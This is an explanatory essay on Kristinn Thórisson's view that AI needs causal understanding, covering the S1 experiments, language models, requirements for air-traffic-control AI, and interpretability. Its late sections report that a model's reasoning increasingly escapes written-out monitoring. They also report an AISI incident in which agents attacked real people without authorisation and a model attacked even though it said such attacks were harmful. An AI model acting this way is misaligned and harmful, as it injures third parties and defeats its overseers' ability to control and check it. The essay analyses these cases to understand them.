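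Nivel and colleagues ran two experiments in which S1 watched two people talk to each other, using animated figures in a virtual room, and then took the place of one of them. In the first, one person told the other to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table, with instructions such as "put it there". S1 watched for about two and a half minutes and then played either part for ten minutes without a mistake.

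The second was a mock television interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and objects such as a can, a newspaper and two kinds of bottle. S1 watched for about 20 hours. It learned to take turns, to work out what "it" and "this" referred to, to combine speech with pointing, and to interrupt when time was running short. Thórisson and colleagues found four minor grammatical errors in its 73 utterances and no errors in its other skills. They regard this as clear evidence that S1 could predict and achieve goals, but only a partial demonstration of explanation and re-creation. They base the claim about explanation on the fact that anyone can inspect S1's models, not on any explanation S1 gave.

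S1 had a fair amount of help. Its seed included commands for moving its hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, along with models of what these commands do. It also included categories such as object type, colour and a speaker's role. The designers set the goals too, such as pleasing the interviewer, which they defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question. Commercial software transcribed the speech, but it made so many mistakes that the designers filtered its output through a list of the 100 permitted words. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) reports that the people S1 watched were two of the system's developers. But S1 received no grammar, and learning to hold even this narrow conversation by watching it was an achievement.

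S1 came to understand interviews but not recycling. To illustrate its abilities, Thórisson and colleagues quote its question about whether making a plastic bottle or a glass bottle releases more greenhouse gases. Nivel and colleagues include the same question, word for word, in their examples of what the two people said. S1 had learned when to ask it and what sort of answer should follow. But nothing it watched would have taught it what happens to glass in a furnace, and in this respect it resembles the man in Searle's room.

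It is also doubtful how far S1's models captured causes. Nivel and colleagues write in their 2013 report that S1 found a correlation between pointing and the word "there", but in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* they call this finding a causal relationship. "Correlation" seems the better word, because pointing doesn't cause people to say "there". Both come from the speaker's wish to indicate a place. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA depended entirely on observation at the time and had difficulty with hidden causes.

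S1 supports the claim that a machine can build small models for itself from little data and use the same models to predict and to plan. S1 learned without experimenting, so the results reveal little about whether a learner has to experiment. They also provide no direct evidence about common sense, because neither experiment with S1 tested for it.

### Language models

Large language models are a much harder test of the argument, which Thórisson and Kremelberg could not have used in 2017. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls assuming in 1983, like most people in AI, that a person would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine before it could use language well. People build no such explanations into today's language models, which acquired their everyday knowledge and their ability to read at the same time, from the same text. Lenat had thought common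 sense had to come first.

This supports much of what the 2017 papers said against hand-written knowledge, since a system that learned automatically overtook the ones that people filled in by hand. But it learned in a way that Thórisson and Kremelberg thought unpromising. They found it "difficult to imagine" how a machine with access only to human-level tokens, such as words, could ever check its knowledge properly. The early language models had little besides such tokens, and their designers gave them no causal models or means of experimenting. Yet a current model can normally say that a glued string may push a button and explain why. Because the string example has long been in print, new variations on it are a better test than the original.

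Language models might refute the hypotheses. If they have common sense without causal models, then common sense doesn't require understanding in Thórisson and Kremelberg's sense. But they may instead have acquired causal models from text, which records other people's experience, including what happened when they tried something. A network that has to predict such reports may do best by representing what causes what. In that case, common sense could still require understanding, but the claim that a learner must do its own experiments would be in doubt.

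Language models partly fit the hypothesis about small models. A language model represents the word "string" by a long list of numbers that changes with the context, not by a single node, so it has some of the flexibility that Thórisson and Kremelberg wanted. But nobody designed those numbers to stand for separate causal relations, and it is hard to tell which relations they capture.

Good answers alone aren't enough to decide between the two readings, as the taxi-route system showed. Defining what to test for is also a problem. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have tested large language models on many kinds of reasoning, sometimes with very impressive results, but that philosophers still have no reasonably successful definition of a cause.

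In a familiar puzzle, two children throw stones at a bottle, and the first stone breaks it just before the second would have. The first throw caused the breakage, although the bottle would have broken without it. A model that gets this case right might still get others wrong, so the 2025 paper recommends a variety of tests.

### Learning by trying things out

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to what Thórisson and Kremelberg had in mind. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Knowing facts about bread or presidents doesn't help. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment.

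If a language model does well on this test, that counts against the idea that only a system designed around explicit causal models can carry out experiments and learn from them. It is still consistent with the idea that experiments are important, because the test requires them.

A good score also makes it harder to claim that the model has no causal models at all. To reach a goal in an unfamiliar environment, a system has to work out what its own actions do, which is a large part of what Thórisson and colleagues mean by having a causal model. But a good score doesn't show whether a system keeps what it has learned and builds on it later, which Thórisson calls cumulative learning and considers essential to general intelligence.

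### Thórisson on current AI

Thórisson remains unconvinced. In remarks his institute, IIIM, reported in 2024, he said that "true understanding comes from interaction and experimentation", and that a valid test of general intelligence would measure whether a system can learn autonomously, innovate, pursue new objectives, and explain, predict and create things. IIIM's *Are Super-Intelligent Machines Coming?* adds, in the institute's own words, that language models replicate human responses through "statistical acrobatics". The article also says that AERA has since learned to control a robot arm that grasps objects of different sizes and shapes. Later that year, after a US commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, Thórisson called the idea laughable and mad, because physicists had a tested theory before they built the bomb and AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence.

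In *New IIIM Report* (May 2026), Thórisson announced a report urging the Nordic and Baltic countries to develop an alternative to American technology companies' AI. He attributes the limits of neural networks to their "statistical foundation". He says current AI can't yet take over the jobs of a large part of the population, because statistical information alone is not enough for most tasks.

That may be true of statistical information, but it doesn't settle what a network can learn from it. A system trained only to predict how far things fall could end up like either LOOK-UP or EQUATION, and you can't tell which from the training method. ARC-AGI-3 also measures learning without a teacher in an unfamiliar setting, which is part of what Thórisson asked for in 2024. His institute has also worked with language models. With Cisco and others, it worked on Ethosight, a video-analysis system that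 adds reasoning to neural networks, including language models, so that it can improve its account of a scene the longer it watches.

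## What understanding adds to trust in an AI system

Thórisson and Kremelberg's two papers are about brittleness and say almost nothing about trust. Thórisson made that connection with Jordi Bieger, his co-author on the paper about testing. In that 2017 paper, Bieger and Thórisson explain why anyone would want to test a machine's understanding. People who give it an important job need to find out whether it understands the job and its own limits, and whether it can improve its understanding when necessary. Put in steps, their argument is roughly this:

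1. Nobody can test a system in every situation it might meet, least of all in circumstances that nobody foresaw when designing it.
2. A system that knows what made its knowledge true in old situations can work out what still holds in a new one. Without this, it may break down, behave unpredictably or have to start learning from scratch.
3. A system with such knowledge is also better placed to recognise when it is out of its depth, and to give reasons for its decisions.
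4. Evidence that a system understands its task is therefore a reason to trust it where nobody has tested it.

Suppose a system has learned from airport records that planes landing three minutes apart land safely. A heavy plane leaves a turbulent wake that can roll a lighter plane behind it, and wakes last longer in calm air. A system that has also learned this can lengthen the gap on a still day when the plane ahead is bigger than any in the records, but one that has learned only the three-minute gap has no reason to change it.

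Some jobs don't need understanding. Bieger and Thórisson accept that memorisation can work for tasks that never change. Lenat and Marcus point out that people trust calculators and calendar apps, which have almost none of the abilities of a general AI, because people know what to use them for. The argument therefore applies mainly to machines that must cope with change.

The last step is the least secure, because evidence of understanding also comes from a limited number of tests. Still, if a system uses the same small model of wakes for every landing, an examiner can learn something about thousands of untried landings from a few well-chosen tests of that model. This works only if the system does use that model, and good answers alone may not show that it does.

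### Why beating people on average may not be enough

In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) apply these ideas to air traffic control. They focus on arrival control, which keeps incoming planes flowing efficiently and a minimum distance apart. Controllers have refined their procedures over about a century and aim to prevent every crash, so they are reluctant to change a method that works. Bieger and Thórisson write that even a system that statistically outperforms people may not be used, because nobody can be sure that it won't fail in unpredictable ways.

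A good record may not be enough reason to trust a system. If a system handles *n* arrivals without a serious failure, you can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, you would need about three million arrivals without a serious failure. Even then, the estimate applies only if future arrivals resemble past ones, and a new type of aircraft or a new procedure could change that.

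People can also fail, but their employers and colleagues can guard against it. Controllers need certificates, take refresher courses, work limited hours and watch each other for unusual behaviour. In 2018, Bieger and Thórisson thought that no such checks yet applied to AI systems, except perhaps measuring response times.

If a machine really would cause fewer crashes, being so cautious about using it leads to avoidable deaths, and Bieger and Thórisson don't weigh this harm. But they don't propose waiting for a perfect machine. They want a system that works beside a human controller, starts with a small part of the job, and learns more of it as people gain confidence in the system.

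### The 19 requirements

To work out what such a system would need, they list 19 requirements in four groups:

| Group | What the system needs |
|---|---|
| Ways of learning | To learn from examples with answers, without feedback, from rewards, and from teaching |
| Cumulative learning | To learn several tasks, learn from experience as it arrives, keep learning throughout its working life, build new knowledge on old, and learn from very few examples |
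| Flexibility | To have parts that users can switch off, know its limits, be robust to change, adapt to new specifications, grow without reprogramming, handle time, and accept inputs and outputs of varying size |
| Understandability | To be legible, traceable, and verifiable in small parts |

Teaching covers demonstrations, explanations, arguments and reading. Bieger and Thórisson say learning from a demonstration requires a deep understanding of the actions. If an air traffic controller slows one plane to let another land first, a system learning from this must recognise what the controller did and translate it into something it can do itself. It may also have to infer why the controller did it.

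Thórisson and Kremelberg regard cumulative learning as crucial to trust. A system that learns to sequence arrivals in spring and to hand planes over to other controllers in summer should still be able to sequence arrivals in autumn. Neural networks often fail at this, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting, because training on a second task changes the connections the first depended on. In a cumulative learner, old knowledge makes new knowledge easier to acquire but remains open to correction. In the abstract of a 2019 paper on the subject, Thórisson and his co-authors wrote that researchers had demonstrated relatively few examples of such learning.

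Flexibility matters because the rules of air traffic control can change from one day to the next. If the minimum separation between aircraft changes, a controller should be able to tell the system, which should apply the new figure almost at once. Retraining one part would be tolerable, but needing to retrain the whole system would show that it can't adapt. Robustness concerns changes that nobody has told the system about. The system should keep making good decisions under the new conditions, or at worst lose performance gradually.

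A system that can detect its limits should notify a person when it has little confidence in a decision. This protects people only if its confidence is reliable. A system with a wrong model may have high confidence when a person should intervene.

### The system's understanding and people's understanding of it

The fourth group is about whether people can understand the system. A system is legible if people can easily read what it has learned, for example as rules. It is traceable if they can follow how it reached a decision, at a level of detail that makes sense to them. It is verifiable only if its functions are small enough to check, preferably automatically.

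In 2017, Bieger and Thórisson distinguished people's ability to understand a machine from the machine's own understanding of its task. Each can exist without the other. A short list of rules may be easy to read but contain only correlations, such as a rule that predicts storms from a barometer. An experienced controller understands air traffic very well, though nobody can read her brain.

The 19 requirements don't include having causal models or understanding air traffic. Bieger and Thórisson would probably say that the system needs such understanding to transfer knowledge, cope with surprises and recognize its limits. That is plausible, but the argument for trust depends on this claim, and a list of requirements can't establish it.

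### How existing designs compared

Bieger and Thórisson then judged eight approaches to AI by the list. They gave a full mark if a typical design met a requirement with little or no change, a half mark if someone might get it to do so with some effort, and no mark otherwise. Neural networks did badly, with a full mark for learning from examples but only half marks for learning from rewards, learning from teaching, and learning several tasks. Bieger and Thórisson also objected that people couldn't tell what a network based its decisions on, introduce it into the work one subtask at a time, or adapt just one part of it.

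Decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests, were easy to understand but poor at reusing what they had learned. AERA and NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) did best. NARS is designed on the assumption that its knowledge and computing resources will always be insufficient. Both systems got full marks for four kinds of learning on which neural networks got one full mark and three half marks. Bieger and Thórisson believed that NARS met every requirement or could be adapted to do so.

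These marks are Bieger and Thórisson's judgements of the designs. They didn't test any of the systems at directing planes, even in a simulation. Thórisson had also helped to build AERA, and he wrote the 2019 paper on cumulative learning with Pei Wang, who created NARS. These connections are a reason to want a trial, though they don't make the marks wrong. Bieger and Thórisson are frank about the practical problems. They estimated that a graduate student with expert help would need about a year to learn NARS well enough to adapt it, and they called AERA poorly documented and difficult to use.

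Several of the criticisms of neural networks no longer hold. In 2018, Bieger and Thórisson thought it was "out of the question" for neural networks to learn from a single example as it arrived. A current language model can often pick up a new rule from one example in its instructions. The same model can do many kinds of task, follow an explanation, and accept a list of planes whose length keeps changing. If a controller tells it the new minimum separation between planes, it can use that figure without retraining.

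Other criticisms still partly apply. A language model's connections normally don't change when it learns something from its instructions, so it won't have that knowledge in later conversations unless someone stores it. Retraining can still damage old skills. And although a model can explain a decision in writing, the explanation may not match how it made the decision.

### Systems that explain their own plans

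Thórisson's group has tried to avoid that mismatch by having a system build an explanation to choose what to do. By 2023, the group had given such explanations three purposes: to uncover hidden patterns, pick out the causes that matter, and expose mistaken background assumptions. *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) describes how a system could use these explanations to plan.

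The system starts from its goal and works backwards through its causal models until it reaches the present situation. The resulting chain is an argument for a plan. The system then searches its knowledge for anything that would make a step fail, which counts as an attack on the plan. For each attack, it looks for a counterattack, such as an action that removes the obstacle. When it has answered every attack it can find, the plan and the arguments that defend it make up the explanation.

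In Thórisson and Kremelberg's example, an agent needs water and sets off along a path to a water hole. It saw a snake nearby earlier, and now it sees a dark shape on the ground. A snake would block the path, so the agent has an argument against its plan. It throws a stone to see whether the shape moves. If the shape stays still, the agent concludes that it isn't a snake and walks on. The agent only has to repair the part of the plan that the snake affects. If someone asks why it threw the stone, the agent gives the reason it acted on.

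This would meet the requirement for traceable decisions well. But an agent can explain its reasoning accurately and still be relying on a bad model. For example, some snakes keep still when a stone lands beside them, and an agent that didn't know this would explain its decision correctly but still step on the snake. Eberding and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation depends on the agent's experience, including any false or incomplete models. A person can at least use the explanation to see which assumption to question. In 2024, Eberding and colleagues were still adding the method to AERA, which couldn't yet handle conflicting goals or compare different ways of reaching the same goal.

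### Adding explicit reasoning to language models

Lenat and Marcus also want an AI that can explain itself, but they propose building it by combining language models with a system like Cyc. They list 16 abilities that a general AI should have if people are to trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. Many, such as the ability to recognize what it doesn't know, resemble Bieger and Thórisson's requirements, but some go further. If new information shows that an earlier answer was wrong, the system may need to tell the people who relied on that answer. If someone keeps asking "why?", it should eventually reach basic facts and be able to give the source of each.

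Cyc could catch some of a language model's falsehoods by looking for arguments against its claims. It could also generate millions or billions of statements too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, and developers could train new models on them. A language model could in turn speed up the work of adding knowledge to Cyc by translating English into its logical language. When Lenat and Marcus had GPT-3 translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked good at first, but in it the date, not a person, had touched the object. They thought Cyc might be able to repair such errors.

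They also suggest that Cyc could supply the explanations that language models lack. People could inspect every step of Cyc's argument, which would help them decide whether an answer is correct. But if Cyc finds an argument for an answer that a network has already produced, the argument doesn't show how the network reached it. The argument would be a good reason to accept that answer but a much weaker reason to trust the network's next answer.

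A related approach also combines machine learning with symbolic components, but makes understanding a condition of robust AI from the start. It defines understanding as knowledge of what depends on what. This is broader than knowledge of causes, since a theorem depends on its axioms but they don't cause it. Like Thórisson's theory, it implies that larger networks and more data may not be enough.

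### Looking inside a neural network

If people could read what happens inside a neural network, they might not need a second system to explain it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, have made some progress. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading out concepts that a language model represents partway through its processing. For instance, if you ask a model for the currency of the country where Mount Fuji is, such a tool might find "Japan" before the model answers "yen". Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the new lens finds such intermediate steps more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary. Anthropic has also trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text.

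This is still far from a complete explanation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. The team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms. It was having more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, but the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

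The need for such tools is growing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check that text for signs of trouble. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a person who reads only the text may miss more of what led to the answer. Neural networks are no longer the complete black boxes that Bieger and Thórisson described, but they are still far from traceable in the sense of the 2018 study.

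### Knowing that an action is harmful and doing it anyway

Even if people could establish that a system understands its task, the system might foresee the effects of an action and take it anyway. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents. It had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation.

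In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model Claude Mythos 5 carried out an attack. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

The model may not have believed what the researchers told it about the target, or it may have been able to answer a question about harm but not used that knowledge when planning. Thórisson and Kremelberg could call the second a failure of understanding, since they expect an agent to use its models when it acts. But the finding also fits a simpler explanation, that the model represented the harm correctly and gave more weight to completing its task. People also knowingly cause harm to get what they want, and understanding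 can make them more dangerous, as it does for a burglar who understands alarms.

Bieger and Thórisson can reply that they never said understanding was enough for trust. They describe trustworthiness as the result of many requirements, and they say their list isn't complete. On this reading, understanding is necessary for trusting a system in new situations, but a system that understands its task can still be untrustworthy for other reasons. The reply is fair, though it limits what the fourth step of the argument can establish. Evidence of understanding is a reason to expect that a system will be able to do the right thing in a new situation, but whether it will choose to also depends on its goals.

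None of the 19 requirements concerns those goals, whereas the 16 abilities Lenat and Marcus list include explicit ethical principles that everyone the system affects can inspect. In a footnote to their 2017 paper, Bieger and Thórisson say that people should make sure a highly capable system understands both its own goals and people's goals. But a system can understand people's goals without sharing them. If its designers rewarded an arrival controller only for the number of landings per hour, it could know exactly how long a wake lasts and that its human colleagues want no accidents, and still bring the next plane in too soon.
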